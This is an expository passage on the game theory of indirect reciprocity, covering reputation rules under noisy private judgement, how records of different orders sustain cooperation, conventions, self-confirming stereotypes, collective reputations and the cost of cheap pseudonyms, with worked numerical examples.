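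Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara all follow stern judging, and Ann mistakes an act of help by Cara for a refusal. Ann now considers Cara bad, while Bob still considers her good. When Bob helps Cara, Ann condemns him for helping a bad person. When Ann later refuses to help Bob, Cara condemns Ann, because she considers Bob good. One mistake has led to three bad opinions, although all three people followed the rule.

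An observer who follows stern judging approves of a donor exactly when the observer and donor agree about the recipient. Two observers who watch the same act will therefore agree about the donor only if they already agreed about the recipient. Disagreements about one person spread to others in this way, and each new misjudgement can add to them. Suppose every observer misjudges 2% of acts and all players start with good reputations. After everyone has acted ten times, the chance that two observers agree about a third person has fallen from 100% to 72%. It eventually approaches 50%, the level expected by chance.

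At that point reputations no longer reward good behaviour. A player who follows the rule helps half the people it meets, and half of its donors help it, so it earns 0.5 on average over one turn as donor and one as recipient. A player who never helps earns 1. Half the observers also approve of this player, since half of them consider any given recipient bad and think the refusal was justified.

Simple standing limits the damage because Ann would not hold Bob's help against him. Disagreements can still spread, because if Ann refused Cara, Bob would think she had refused a good person. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, and traces the difference mainly to how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient.

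Hilbe and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2018 by simulating the leading eight under private, error-prone judgement. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) reviews earlier work of this kind and concludes that cooperation is very hard to maintain under such judgement. It calls the search for conditions that allow cooperation to survive one of the field's major open problems.

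The models above give everyone the same error rate, but some people are less careful than others. If careless players did better than careful ones, they would spread and the rule would decay. Le and Baek (2025), in *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness*, examine this for simple standing and find a threshold in how the rule responds to error-prone players. A rule that survives occasional mistakes may therefore still fail when some players make more than others.

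### Ways of restoring agreement

Theorists have proposed remedies including public institutions that announce reputations, gossip, and judgements based on more than one act. The next table shows stern judging with these remedies at the same 2% misjudgement rate, assuming that observers watch the same acts and that nearly everyone follows the rule. Payoffs cover one turn as donor and one as recipient.

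| How observers form opinions | Approve of a rule-follower | Approve of someone who never helps | Payoff to the rule-follower | Payoff to someone who never helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges alone from one act | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All adopt an institution's verdict | 98% | 4% | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Half the time, each adopts one witness's verdict | 89% | 13% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Each judges alone from two acts and approves if either was good | Almost 100% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
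| Each judges alone from two acts and approves only if both were good | 35% | 41% | 0.35 | 0.82 |

With these payoffs, following the rule beats never helping as long as the institution misjudges fewer than one act in four. The rule can tolerate this many errors because everyone acts on the same ones. But everyone must accept the institution's verdicts, and its errors must be random. An institution that took bribes from defectors would do more harm than one that made the same number of honest mistakes.

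Gossip can work even if people often ignore it. In the model behind the table, following the rule does better than never helping once observers adopt the witness's verdict a little more than 20% of the time. This result depends heavily on the observers having watched the same act. If each observer based its own opinion on a different act, only 65% would approve of a rule-follower even if they adopted gossip half the time, and never helping would do slightly better.

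Gossip must also be truthful. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* analyses a donation game in which only the recipient sees what the donor did and broadcasts a message about it. If the game has no known end and recipients tell the truth, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least c/b, the same condition as when everyone sees every act. Without messages, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. This is still an equilibrium with messages, because donors gain nothing from being praised if other donors ignore the praise.

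Michel-Mata and colleagues proposed in 2024 that observers judge from several observations instead of one. As the table shows, this helps only if observers are forgiving. An observer who approves of anyone with at least one good act out of two will condemn a rule-follower only after two unfavourable judgements, which is rare while opinions mostly agree. Someone who never helps gets two chances to benefit from an error, but still receives only 4% approval. The forgiving rule can also restore lost agreement. If opinions start as coin tosses and observers see everyone act twice per round, the chance that two observers agree rises to 98% in four rounds. Requiring two good acts makes the original problem worse, since an unfavourable judgement of either act is enough to condemn a rule-follower.

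This remedy requires more information about each person, so it is least useful for newcomers. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes replacing the two labels with graded scores, so that one bad report does not necessarily turn a good reputation bad.

These remedies were designed for encounters between two players. In a group project, a donor may face good and bad recipients at once and can't help only the good ones. It had been unclear which judging rules other than image scoring could support cooperation in such cases. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* sets out a framework for them.

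### What labels leave out

Most of these models assign a reputation by rule and don't calculate how likely it is to be right. A good label earned yesterday with one act counts as much as one kept for years. The label also doesn't reflect how common mistakes are or how many people in the population behave well.

*Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) models observers who consider how common good people are when they judge an act. Suppose good people accidentally refuse to help 5% of the time and bad people always refuse. If 98% of the population are good, an observer who sees someone refuse once should still think it 71% likely that the person is good. If only half the population are good, the probability is 5%. Image scoring labels the person bad in both cases.

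The Bayesian observer has more accurate beliefs, but acting on them can weaken cooperation. In the first population, observers who help anyone they consider probably good will excuse a single refusal, so a player can occasionally refuse on purpose and still receive help. Pei's customers likewise kept trusting a seller they knew to have lapsed. Observers who follow a fixed rule of punishing every unjustified refusal often misjudge the person, but they give everyone a stronger reason to help.

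A good label also doesn't reveal a player's strategy. Under simple standing, unconditional cooperators and discriminators can both keep good reputations, and donors treat them alike. The difference matters to the population because defectors thrive on unconditional help. An observer could tell unconditional cooperators from discriminators only by watching how they treat recipients with bad reputations.

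The "Bayesian Reciprocator" in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) tries to infer other players' strategies. It starts with a prior over types of player and updates it by watching strangers deal with one another. In one simulation, four Bayesian Reciprocators shared a population with three selfish and three altruistic players. No pair met more than once, but everyone could watch every encounter, and the Reciprocators' beliefs moved quickly towards each player's true type. The strategy also works unchanged for direct reciprocity, since a partner's treatment of others is just another source of data about its type.

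## Theory: how much a record must contain to support cooperation

The Bayesian Reciprocator observes every encounter in its group. In a population of millions, a player may know only a few facts about each new partner, and economists have asked how few are enough to support cooperation. The players in their models reason as carefully as the firms and customers in reputation models, but all have the same role. In each round, a player meets a new partner, and the two choose simultaneously in a prisoner's dilemma.

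Two numbers, g and ℓ, describe the game when payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A player gains g by defecting on a cooperator and loses ℓ by cooperating with a defector. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, both g and ℓ are 1.

### Cooperation without records

Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that a population can cooperate even if players know nothing about their partners. In their *contagion* strategies, each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects on everyone from then on. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round, so whoever defected first soon runs out of people to exploit.

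At this rate of doubling, a persistent defector can exploit about ten partners in a population of a thousand and about twenty in a population of a million. If g is 1, contagion deters defection when the discount factor is above about 0.93 in the smaller population and 0.97 in the larger one. For any fixed discount factor, contagion fails once the population is large enough, but Wolitzky points out that the required patience grows only logarithmically with population size.

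Players must also be willing to spread the contagion. Someone whose partner has just defected may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting would lead more of the population to defect. Kandori's version therefore worked only if ℓ was large. Ellison softened the punishment, for instance by letting a random public event occasionally restart cooperation.

A more serious obstacle is that some people defect whatever happens. Ellison recognised that a large population almost certainly contains at least one of them, so players would assume that contagion had already begun even if every partner so far had cooperated. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that no other strategy avoids the problem. If each player has a small, independent chance of being committed to defection, average payoffs in a large enough population are close to those of universal defection in every equilibrium, however patient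 the players are. An ordinary player who always defects makes the population look as if it had one more committed defector, and the others barely react because they cannot distinguish 10,000 committed defectors from 10,001.

Recognising partners doesn't help much unless the same pairs meet often. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that gossip can restore cooperation, but in their construction partners tell each other the standing of everyone else in the population.

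### A population with records

Clark and colleagues instead give every player in an infinitely large population a record. Players survive each round with a fixed probability, and newcomers with identical blank records replace those who leave. Partners see only each other's records, and the system sometimes records an action wrongly. Players don't know when the society began, so their strategies can't depend on the date.

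The analysis concerns *steady states*, in which the share of players with each record stays constant while individuals come and go. It also requires *strict* equilibria, in which any player who departs from their strategy does worse. This excludes strategies like image scoring, which players have no incentive to follow. The main results describe what is possible when players live long and errors are rare.

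Even rare errors can leave many players with undeserved bad records if those records are permanent. Suppose players live for 1,000 encounters on average, and one encounter in 1,000 wrongly gives a player a bad record for life. In a steady state, about half the population will have bad records.

### Why second-order records are enough

With second-order records, players can avoid this by making punishment temporary. Everyone starts in good standing. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing, and both defect otherwise. A player loses its good standing if the record of an encounter shows anything other than mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and regains it after M recorded mutual defections. If M is 10 and the error rate is again one in 1,000, only about 1% of players are in bad standing at any time.

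A player who defects on a partner in good standing gains g once but forgoes about ten rounds of mutual cooperation. A player who cooperates with a partner in bad standing loses ℓ and damages their own standing. Players in bad standing do better by defecting, because their partners are defecting and only mutual defections count towards recovery.

A partner's action reveals enough about their standing that the record doesn't need to include it. If the partner cooperated, both players were in good standing, so defecting was unjustified. This inference works only if partners choose before they fully see each other's actions. If players can act before their partners have a chance to respond, no strict equilibrium with first- or second-order records supports cooperation, but a record that also takes account of the partner's record can still support it.

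Clark and colleagues extend the construction to other symmetric two-player games. Second-order records can support any action that, when everyone takes it, gives each player a higher payoff than a player could secure against a partner trying to minimize that player's payoff.

### Why first-order records support less

A first-order record doesn't show what the partner did, so every defection lowers a player's future payoff by the same amount, w. Players will cooperate with cooperators only if w is greater than g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. They will defect on defectors only if w is less than ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both conditions can hold only if g < ℓ.

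Clark and colleagues call such a game *strictly supermodular*. One example is a group of animals mobbing a predator, which is always risky but much less so when others join in. With first-order records, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to defect whenever g is at least as large as ℓ. In the donation game g equals ℓ, so first-order records fail there for the same reason that image scoring does.

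The difficulty disappears if players can walk away from an encounter, which gives both a payoff between 0 and 1. Players then punish partners with bad records by leaving. Leaving needn't harm their own records, because nobody is tempted to leave a partner who is about to cooperate. First-order records can then support cooperation for any g and ℓ. This supports the view that human cooperation depends more on avoiding cheats than on accepting a loss to punish them.

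Without an exit, g < ℓ is necessary but not sufficient for first-order records to support cooperation. Clark and colleagues call a prisoner's dilemma *mild* if g < 1 and *severe* otherwise, and *strongly supermodular* if ℓ > g + g². They show that first-order records can support nearly full cooperation if the game is strongly supermodular, or if it is both mild and strictly supermodular. In all other cases, these records support no cooperation. The result covers strict equilibria that are also *coordination-proof*, a condition explained below.

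In each game in the next table, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1, so g is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator minus 2, and ℓ is 1 minus the payoff from cooperating with a defector.

| Payoff from cooperating alone | Payoff from defecting on a cooperator | g | ℓ | Kind of game | Cooperation with first-order records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
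| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Not strictly supermodular | None |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Strictly supermodular and mild | Nearly full |
| −0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Strictly but not strongly supermodular, severe | None |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Strongly supermodular, severe | Nearly full |

The last two games differ only in how much a cooperator loses when its partner defects. Surprisingly, cooperation is possible in the game where the cooperator loses more.

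### Coordination-proofness and supercooperators

In a strict equilibrium with first-order records, a player behaves in one of three ways, depending on its record. *Defectors* always defect, and *supercooperators* always cooperate, even with partners who will defect on them. *Preciprocators* cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate and defect on the rest.

An equilibrium is coordination-proof if partners never settle for a stable outcome when another stable outcome is better for both. When two preciprocators meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and both players prefer cooperation. In a coordination-proof equilibrium, preciprocators therefore always cooperate with each other. The condition rules out punishments that two partners could avoid by agreeing on what to do, if avoiding them would benefit both.

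Suppose there are no supercooperators. Every encounter then ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so each punishment lowers the punished player's payoff by 1. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) explain in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* that each defection must therefore lead to at least g punishments. But punishing someone puts a defection on the punisher's own record, which must lead to at least g more punishments. If g is 1 or above, these chains of defections don't die out, and errors keep starting new ones, so cooperation can't last.

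Supercooperators slow this process because they don't defect on players with bad records. However, a lifelong defector earns 1 + g whenever it meets one. If supercooperators make up a share S of the population, S must be below 1/(1 + g), or newcomers would do better to defect all their lives. If preciprocators make up a share P, deterring defection also requires

P + S(ℓ − g) > g.

In the third game, this means P + 0.5S must exceed 1, which is impossible because P and S add up to at most 1. In the fourth game, P + 2S must exceed 1 and S must be below one half. A population with 70% preciprocators and 25% supercooperators meets both conditions.

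The supercooperators in Clark and colleagues' construction are players with so many recorded defections that one more would make them defectors for life. They would rather lose ℓ by cooperating with a defector than take that risk. Preciprocators have better records, so they can defect on defectors without that risk. In this equilibrium, the players who cooperate with everyone therefore have worse records than those who cooperate selectively. Newcomers are less trustworthy than either group, because they defect until their records show a certain number of defections.

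### Counting defections

The strategies behind these results also use *threading*, a device Ellison introduced. If lives are long, permanently losing a good record reduces a player's future payoff by far more than ℓ, so players would cooperate even with defectors to protect their records. With threading, players divide time into, say, ten interleaved sequences, so that a defection in round 1 affects only rounds 11, 21 and so on. This reduces the future loss from a defection to between g and ℓ, but Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable.

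*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) examines what a population can do when records contain only each player's own actions. A player's record is the number of times they are recorded as defecting, including times they cooperated but were recorded wrongly. A record is good as long as this number is below K, and bad forever after. Two players with good records cooperate, and any other pair defects.

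If K is too low, errors soon ruin almost everyone's record. If it is too high, players with clean records can defect safely for a long time. The share of players with good records, μ, is also limited. A player one recorded defection away from exclusion keeps its good record until it meets a partner with a bad one and has to defect. Ignoring errors, it can expect μ/(1 − μ) cooperative encounters before that happens. If it cooperated with that partner instead, at a loss of ℓ, it could expect the same number again. To prevent this, μ/(1 − μ) must be less than ℓ, so μ must be less than ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

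To deter defection against good partners, μ must exceed g, so the strategy works only if g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ). In the second game in the table, between 50% and 71% of players can have good records. Even at 71%, only about half of encounters are between two players with good records. Without supercooperators, the strategy fails in the fourth game.

The population's initial records can also affect how much it cooperates in the long run, even when everyone follows the same strategy. In one example, players live for five encounters on average, the system records 2% of cooperative acts wrongly, and K is 2. The population then has three possible steady states. It converges to the most cooperative one if initial records are good enough and to the least cooperative one if they are bad enough.

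### Seeing a few past actions

Satoru Takahashi (2010) studied a fixed population of immortal players who can see everything their current partner has done. He found a strict equilibrium with full cooperation when g < ℓ. For other prisoner's dilemmas he constructed *belief-free* equilibria, in which the future consequences of defecting leave players exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to cooperate more often with partners who have better records.

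*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) shows that this indifference disappears when a small share of players are commitment types. Players in the model are perfectly patient and see k randomly chosen past actions of each partner. Because some players are now more prone to defect than others, a partner who has defected before is more likely to defect again. Unless g equals ℓ, this changes how much an observer gains by defecting, so the observer is no longer indifferent. Contagion also fails, because committed defectors would already have triggered it.

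If g > ℓ, players gain most by defecting on the partners most likely to cooperate. A good record then gives others more reason to defect, and universal defection is the only equilibrium. This result requires that players respond only to the sampled actions. For players who can also consider their own history or the date, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.

If g < ℓ and players see k ≥ 2 of a partner's past actions, essentially one combination of strategies supports full cooperation. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample contains no defections and defects on a partner with two or more. When the sample contains exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate. If nobody punished a single visible defection, players could defect occasionally with almost no risk that a partner would see two. But if everybody punished it, each defection would appear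 in k later samples on average and cause k more defections.

Heller and Mohlin give an example with g = 1 and ℓ = 3, the fourth game in the table. Players see two of a partner's past actions, and the commitment types choose each action at random. A partner with one visible defection has a one in three chance of being a commitment type. Otherwise it is an ordinary player who was punishing someone else and will probably cooperate now, so the chance that this partner defects is only one in six.

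| Defections in the sample | Chance that the partner defects | Immediate gain from defecting | Future loss from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.33 |

The future loss is the same in every row because later partners see only that the player defected. The defection will appear in two later samples on average. In equilibrium, one sixth of ordinary players react to a single defection, and each reaction lowers the player's payoff by 4, from 1 to −3. The expected loss is therefore 2 × 1/6 × 4 = 1.33. This equals the immediate gain from defecting against a partner with one visible defection, so players can respond to such a partner differently.

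Additional information can make cooperation harder to sustain. If players see what both sides did in each sampled encounter, cooperation requires g < (1 + ℓ)/2. With g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5, players can sustain cooperation when they see only their partner's actions, but not when they see both sides' actions. Temptation in such games is so strong that players must punish most visible defections. As a result, most players seen defecting are ordinary players who were punishing someone. A partner who defected on a defector then seems more likely to defect again than one who defected on a cooperator, so observers have more reason to punish the justified defection.

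If the sample shows only how a partner treated cooperators, players can punish defectors without the punishment appearing in their own records, and cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the models disagree

In the third game, where g = 1 and ℓ = 1.5, Takahashi finds that first-order information can support cooperation, as do Heller and Mohlin, while Clark and colleagues find that it can't.

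Takahashi's equilibrium has no errors, so nobody needs to punish anyone and defection never starts to spread. According to Wolitzky, adding errors would eventually lead everyone to defect. This decline may hardly affect payoffs counted from a known first period, but it rules out a cooperative steady state.

Heller and Mohlin do allow for defections, but punishment in their model is harsher. Clark and colleagues' players see each other's records, so they know when they are about to be punished and defect too, losing only 1. Heller and Mohlin's players don't know which of their past actions a partner has seen, so they cooperate while the partner defects and lose 1 + ℓ, or 2.5 in this game. Because each punishment is harsher, fewer are needed to deter defection, and the chains can die out. Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium also requires players to be indifferent after seeing one defection, and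 Clark and colleagues' strictness condition rules out that indifference.

The models also differ in what a bad entry reveals. In Clark and colleagues' model, errors affect everyone alike, so a record predicts behaviour only because the equilibrium strategy depends on it. In models with commitment types, some agents misbehave persistently, so the record is also evidence about the person.

### Limited and altered records

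Limiting how far back a record goes can also undermine cooperation. Bhaskar and Thomas, whose work Wolitzky summarises, consider lenders who see what a borrower did in the last T periods. If a borrower's only default was exactly T periods ago, the default is about to drop off the record, so the borrower has as much reason to repay as one who never defaulted. Lenders will therefore lend to this borrower, which makes the oldest period of the record irrelevant. The same argument applies to a default T−1 periods ago, and so on until no lending is possible. Lending becomes possible if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the last T periods, because they can no longer pick out the oldest defaults.

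First-order records are vulnerable to tampering. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) finds that cooperation in a strict equilibrium is impossible if players can erase their records. Some strategies also reward players for making their records worse. For example, if players regain good standing after a set number of recorded defections, a player in bad standing would gain by inventing more. Clark and colleagues show that when records are noisy counts of defections, the only coordination-proof strategies without this weakness make exclusion permanent.

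Players may also discard a record by returning under a new name. Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that, if players sometimes make mistakes, these name changes limit how much cooperation a population can achieve, however patient its members are. Populations can get close to the limit by making newcomers "pay dues". Newcomers always cooperate, while established players sometimes defect on them, which discourages players from starting again.

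Most of this work takes the record system as given, although someone has to supply the information. Clark and colleagues suggest that first-order information is easier to collect, since players have no reason to lie about a partner if the report doesn't affect their own record. They leave open how a society could get honest reports about both sides of an encounter.

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies a much smaller record. Each player has one encounter when young and another when old, and only the second partner sees the record, a single bit about the first encounter. A player's record can therefore affect only one later encounter, and the paper shows which types of player end up with each value of the bit.

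## Theory: when following a shared expectation serves everyone

Many of the games above have several equilibria, and a population can settle in a poor one. An agent that reads its new partners' records may learn which equilibrium they follow, but it still has to decide whether to follow it too. That decision depends on whether each party gains by conforming if the others conform, whether the result is better for each party than what would realistically happen otherwise, and whether both remain true when the expectation is partly wrong.

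### Conventions and correlated equilibrium

A convention is an equilibrium, so each person does best by conforming as long as the others conform. Lewis's definition also requires that nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. Driving on the right meets this condition. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium but fails the condition, because each player would be better off if the other cooperated.

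In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device such as a traffic light gives each agent a recommendation. Following it is each agent's best choice, given what the agent can infer from it about the others' recommendations and assuming that the others follow theirs.

Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one does, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7, and if neither does, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who goes first gives each driver 4.5 on average. Aumann showed that private recommendations can do better. Suppose a device chooses with equal probability between three outcomes: both drivers give way, only the first does, or only the second does. It tells each driver only their own part. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will give way, so going is best. A driver who hears "give way" knows the other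 is equally likely to go or give way, and so expects 4 from giving way and 3.5 from going. Both therefore comply and average 5. If the drivers could see each other's recommendations, the scheme would fail, because a driver who knew that both were supposed to give way would go.

Records can serve as signals of this kind. For example, a population could let whichever of two agents has the longer record choose the outcome.

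Aumann also showed in 1987 that if agents share a prior and their rationality is common knowledge, their actions will follow a correlated equilibrium. This is not guaranteed when their priors differ, and agents who each act sensibly on their own expectations may together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

### Distrust in the stag hunt

In Skyrms's stag hunt, an agent should hunt deer only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. Suppose everyone is willing to hunt deer on those terms and uses the share of deer hunts in last season's records as the probability. If that share is 76%, everyone hunts deer, but if it is 74%, everyone hunts hares and next season's records contain no deer hunts. Those records look the same as those of a population with no interest in deer, so reading more of them would not reveal that everyone was willing to hunt deer if others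 did.

Conforming is each agent's best choice in both populations, although everyone would be better off if all of them hunted deer. The deer convention is also easier to disrupt. Deer hunters keep hunting deer only while the system misrecords less than 25% of their hunts as hare hunts, whereas hare hunters keep hunting hares until it misrecords 75% of theirs as deer hunts. Trusting too much does more harm than trusting too little, because a deer hunter whose partner takes a hare gets 3 less than it could have, while a hare hunter whose partner hunts deer gets only 1 less.

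### When agents prefer different conventions

In a *battle of the sexes*, two agents want to coordinate but disagree about how. Suppose firms X and Y each have a technical standard. If both use X's standard, X gets 2 and Y gets 1. If both use Y's, the payoffs are reversed, and if they use different ones, both get 0. If Y thinks X will use its own standard with probability p, Y expects p from using X's standard and 2(1 − p) from using its own, so Y does better using X's standard if p is above two thirds. X does better using its own standard if it thinks the probability that Y will use X's standard is above one third.

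The game has one other equilibrium, in which each firm chooses its own standard two thirds of the time. The firms then fail to match in five encounters out of nine, and each gets two thirds of a point on average. A convention of using X's standard is a Pareto improvement on this equilibrium, even though Y would prefer a convention of using its own. Switching from that convention to Y's standard would not be a Pareto improvement, because X would lose 1. Taking turns would not be one either, because it would raise Y's average payoff to 1.5 but lower X's from 2 to 1.5.

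Suppose many pairs of firms like these meet, and the records show only how often firms of both kinds used X's standard. If the share is above two thirds, everyone uses X's standard, and if it is below one third, everyone uses Y's. In between, every firm uses its own standard and every encounter is a mismatch. X's standard then makes up half of the recorded choices, so the next firms to read the records also use their own. Both sides would do better under either convention, but accurate records keep them from reaching one.

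### Self-confirming stereotypes

Employers' beliefs about a group can also be accurate only because employers hold them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model workers who decide whether to train for a skilled job before they know which employer they will meet. Employers see a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker trained. The groups start out identical.

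The simplest case in their paper has three test results: pass, unclear and fail. Suppose a trained worker passes 60% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result, while an untrained worker fails 80% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. The skilled job is worth 1 to any worker, and the burden of training varies evenly across workers from 0 to 1. An employer gains 1 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses 5 by giving it to an untrained one, so it should accept workers with unclear results only if it thinks at least 71% of their group trained.

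If workers expect employers to accept unclear results, training raises their chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%, so 80% of them train, which is enough to justify accepting unclear results. If they expect employers to reject unclear results, training raises the chance from 0% to 60%, so only 60% train, which is too few to justify accepting them.

| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
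|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 80% | 60% |
| Workers who get the skilled job | 84% | 36% |
| Average payoff per worker | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Employer's payoff per worker | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Employers may accept unclear results from a majority group and reject them from a minority. Minority workers lose most from this, but employers lose too. Even so, if only one employer began accepting unclear results from minority workers, it would do worse. Workers would not know they were going to meet this employer, so their training rate would stay at 60%, and the employer's payoff per minority worker would fall from 0.36 to 0.20.

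A law that requires employers to give the skilled job to both groups at the same rate can make matters worse. If fewer than one worker in sixteen belongs to the minority, employers in this example would comply by giving the job to some minority workers who fail the test. Minority workers would then have less reason to train, and their training rate would drop from 60% to 40% once they adjusted to the new policy, and later settle at 20%. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*. In other cases the same law removes the stereotype. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect this to happen if the test reveals little about training, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the best incentives.

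Coate and Loury's preferred remedy is to reward the workers. In the example, suppose minority workers who got the skilled job received a bonus worth 20% of its value. Then 72% of them would train even if employers still rejected unclear results. Since this is just above the 71% that employers require, employers would start accepting those results, and 80% of minority workers would train even after the bonus ended. The bonus fails if employers never give minority workers the skilled job, because the workers then see no chance of collecting it. Coate and Loury suggest that affirmative action may be the only remedy in that case.

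### Inheriting a group's bad name

Employers in that model cannot look up a worker's past. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) gives each agent a record that partners see imperfectly, and finds that a scandal can keep damaging a group long after everyone involved has left.

In Tirole's model, some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it benefits them. A partner may discover that an agent has cheated, but doesn't know how long the agent has been around. An agent with no known offences may therefore be honest, new, or lucky not to have been caught. Partners give a more valuable task to agents they trust.

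Suppose 30% of agents are honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. One agent in ten leaves each period, and a new one replaces it. Partners discover past cheating half the time, and they trust an agent only if it is at least 75% likely to behave honestly. For an agent with no known offences, that likelihood is 94% if opportunists behave honestly and 44% if they cheat, so partners trust it only in the first case. Suppose also that being trusted is worth 1 per period to an opportunist, cheating gains it 0.35, and its discount factor is 0.8, including the risk of leaving. Both situations can then last. Opportunists are worse off in the one where they cheat, because they get 0.35 instead of 1 per period.

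Suppose that cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every opportunist does it. In this version of the model, further offences don't raise the chance of discovery, so these agents have no reason to stop. New opportunists arrive with clean records, but even if they all behaved honestly, partners would need six periods before they could trust an agent with no known offences. A newcomer that cheats throughout those six periods gains 1.29 and loses at most 0.66 through later discovery. It therefore cheats, the suspicion persists, and the next newcomer faces the same choice. A crackdown that stopped cheating for one period would also fail, because agents who arrived afterwards would still face five periods of distrust.

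The trap hurts honest agents, whom nobody trusts, and partners, who have to settle for the less valuable task. A group that controls its own membership can escape by replacing everyone, as when a firm dismisses its entire workforce, including the honest workers, and hires again. The trap depends on partners not knowing when each agent joined. If they knew an agent had joined after the scandal, the scandal would be no reason to distrust it.

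Tirole uses a similar model to explain extortion. Some officials never provide a service without a bribe, and opportunistic officials imitate them because providing it for free might give them a reputation for not insisting on bribes. Firms pay because they expect officials to refuse otherwise. Each side is doing the best it can given what the other does, but the same model has another equilibrium in which firms get the service without paying.

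### Dues for newcomers

We can learn little from an agent's arrival date if agents can return under new names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a large population playing the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. In each period, some players leave and new ones replace them, and anybody can take a new name for free.

If nobody ever made a mistake, such a population could welcome newcomers and still cooperate fully. Players would only have to agree that everyone defects forever once anyone has defected. Each player would then have a reason to conform, and no arrangement could give the population a higher average payoff. But a single accidental defection would end cooperation for good.

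Imposing dues on newcomers is sturdier. If one player in ten leaves each period, established players with good records need to defect on newcomers 58% of the time to deter cheating. Newcomers then expect −0.05 from their first encounter, while established players expect 1.06 from each encounter. An established player who cheats a partner gains 1 immediately. Starting again under a new name lowers its next payoff by 1.11, but there is a 10% chance that it will have left by then, so the expected loss is also 1.

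An average player loses about 0.53 to net dues out of a possible lifetime payoff of 10, or 5%. The loss rises to 11% if one player in five leaves each period and falls to 0.5% if only one in a hundred does. Someone who leaves after one encounter gains nothing from it on average, while someone who stays for fifty loses only a small share of their payoff to dues. Newcomers would be better off if established players broke the rule, so the dues are not a convention in Lewis's sense.

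In a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can do appreciably better, because established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a new name unattractive. Letting established players exploit newcomers is the least wasteful way to create this gap, because the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, a net loss of 1. Having newcomers build trust through low-stakes encounters wastes more. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, find that name changes also weaken reciprocal strategies in an evolutionary model.

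An entry fee would avoid wasted encounters, but it affects rich and poor players differently. Suppose a given fee matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee large enough to deter rich players from cheating and re-entering would then reduce a poor player's payoff by about 111, although that player could gain only 10 by joining.

Friedman and Resnick propose identifiers that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying, then signs the new identifier without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players then know that the holder has no second identifier of this kind, but not who the holder is. If players defect on anyone without such an identifier, everyone will use one, and newcomers no longer need to accept poor treatment at first. The intermediary must be able to tell people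 apart, so the scheme excludes anyone who can't prove who they are.

### Two patient agents

An agent in a poor equilibrium might try to improve its partners' expectations by setting an example. This can work with a series of newcomers, as Fudenberg and Levine's theorem shows, but it may fail with a single partner who is equally patient.

Wolitzky illustrates this with a game in which both players get 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each player has some chance of being committed to B. If that chance is small enough and the players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing, even though it seems that either could bring about mutual B by choosing it repeatedly. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, had proved a similar result for the case where only one player might be committed.

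A newcomer who expects B will choose B, since only the present encounter matters to them. A long-lived partner also considers later rounds. The partner may suspect that the other player will choose B only until someone matches that choice. A long run of B's doesn't refute this suspicion, because the partner has never tried matching. For a patient player, the gain from a single match is also tiny compared with what might follow.

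Suppose one player always chooses B and its partner gives in after n rounds. The first player's average payoff is then δⁿ. With newcomers, n has an upper limit that doesn't depend on δ, so the payoff approaches 1 as the first player becomes more patient. But an equally patient partner may hold out longer as both players become more patient. If it holds out for 300 rounds when δ is 0.99 and for 3,000 when δ is 0.999, the first player's average payoff is only about 0.05 in both cases.

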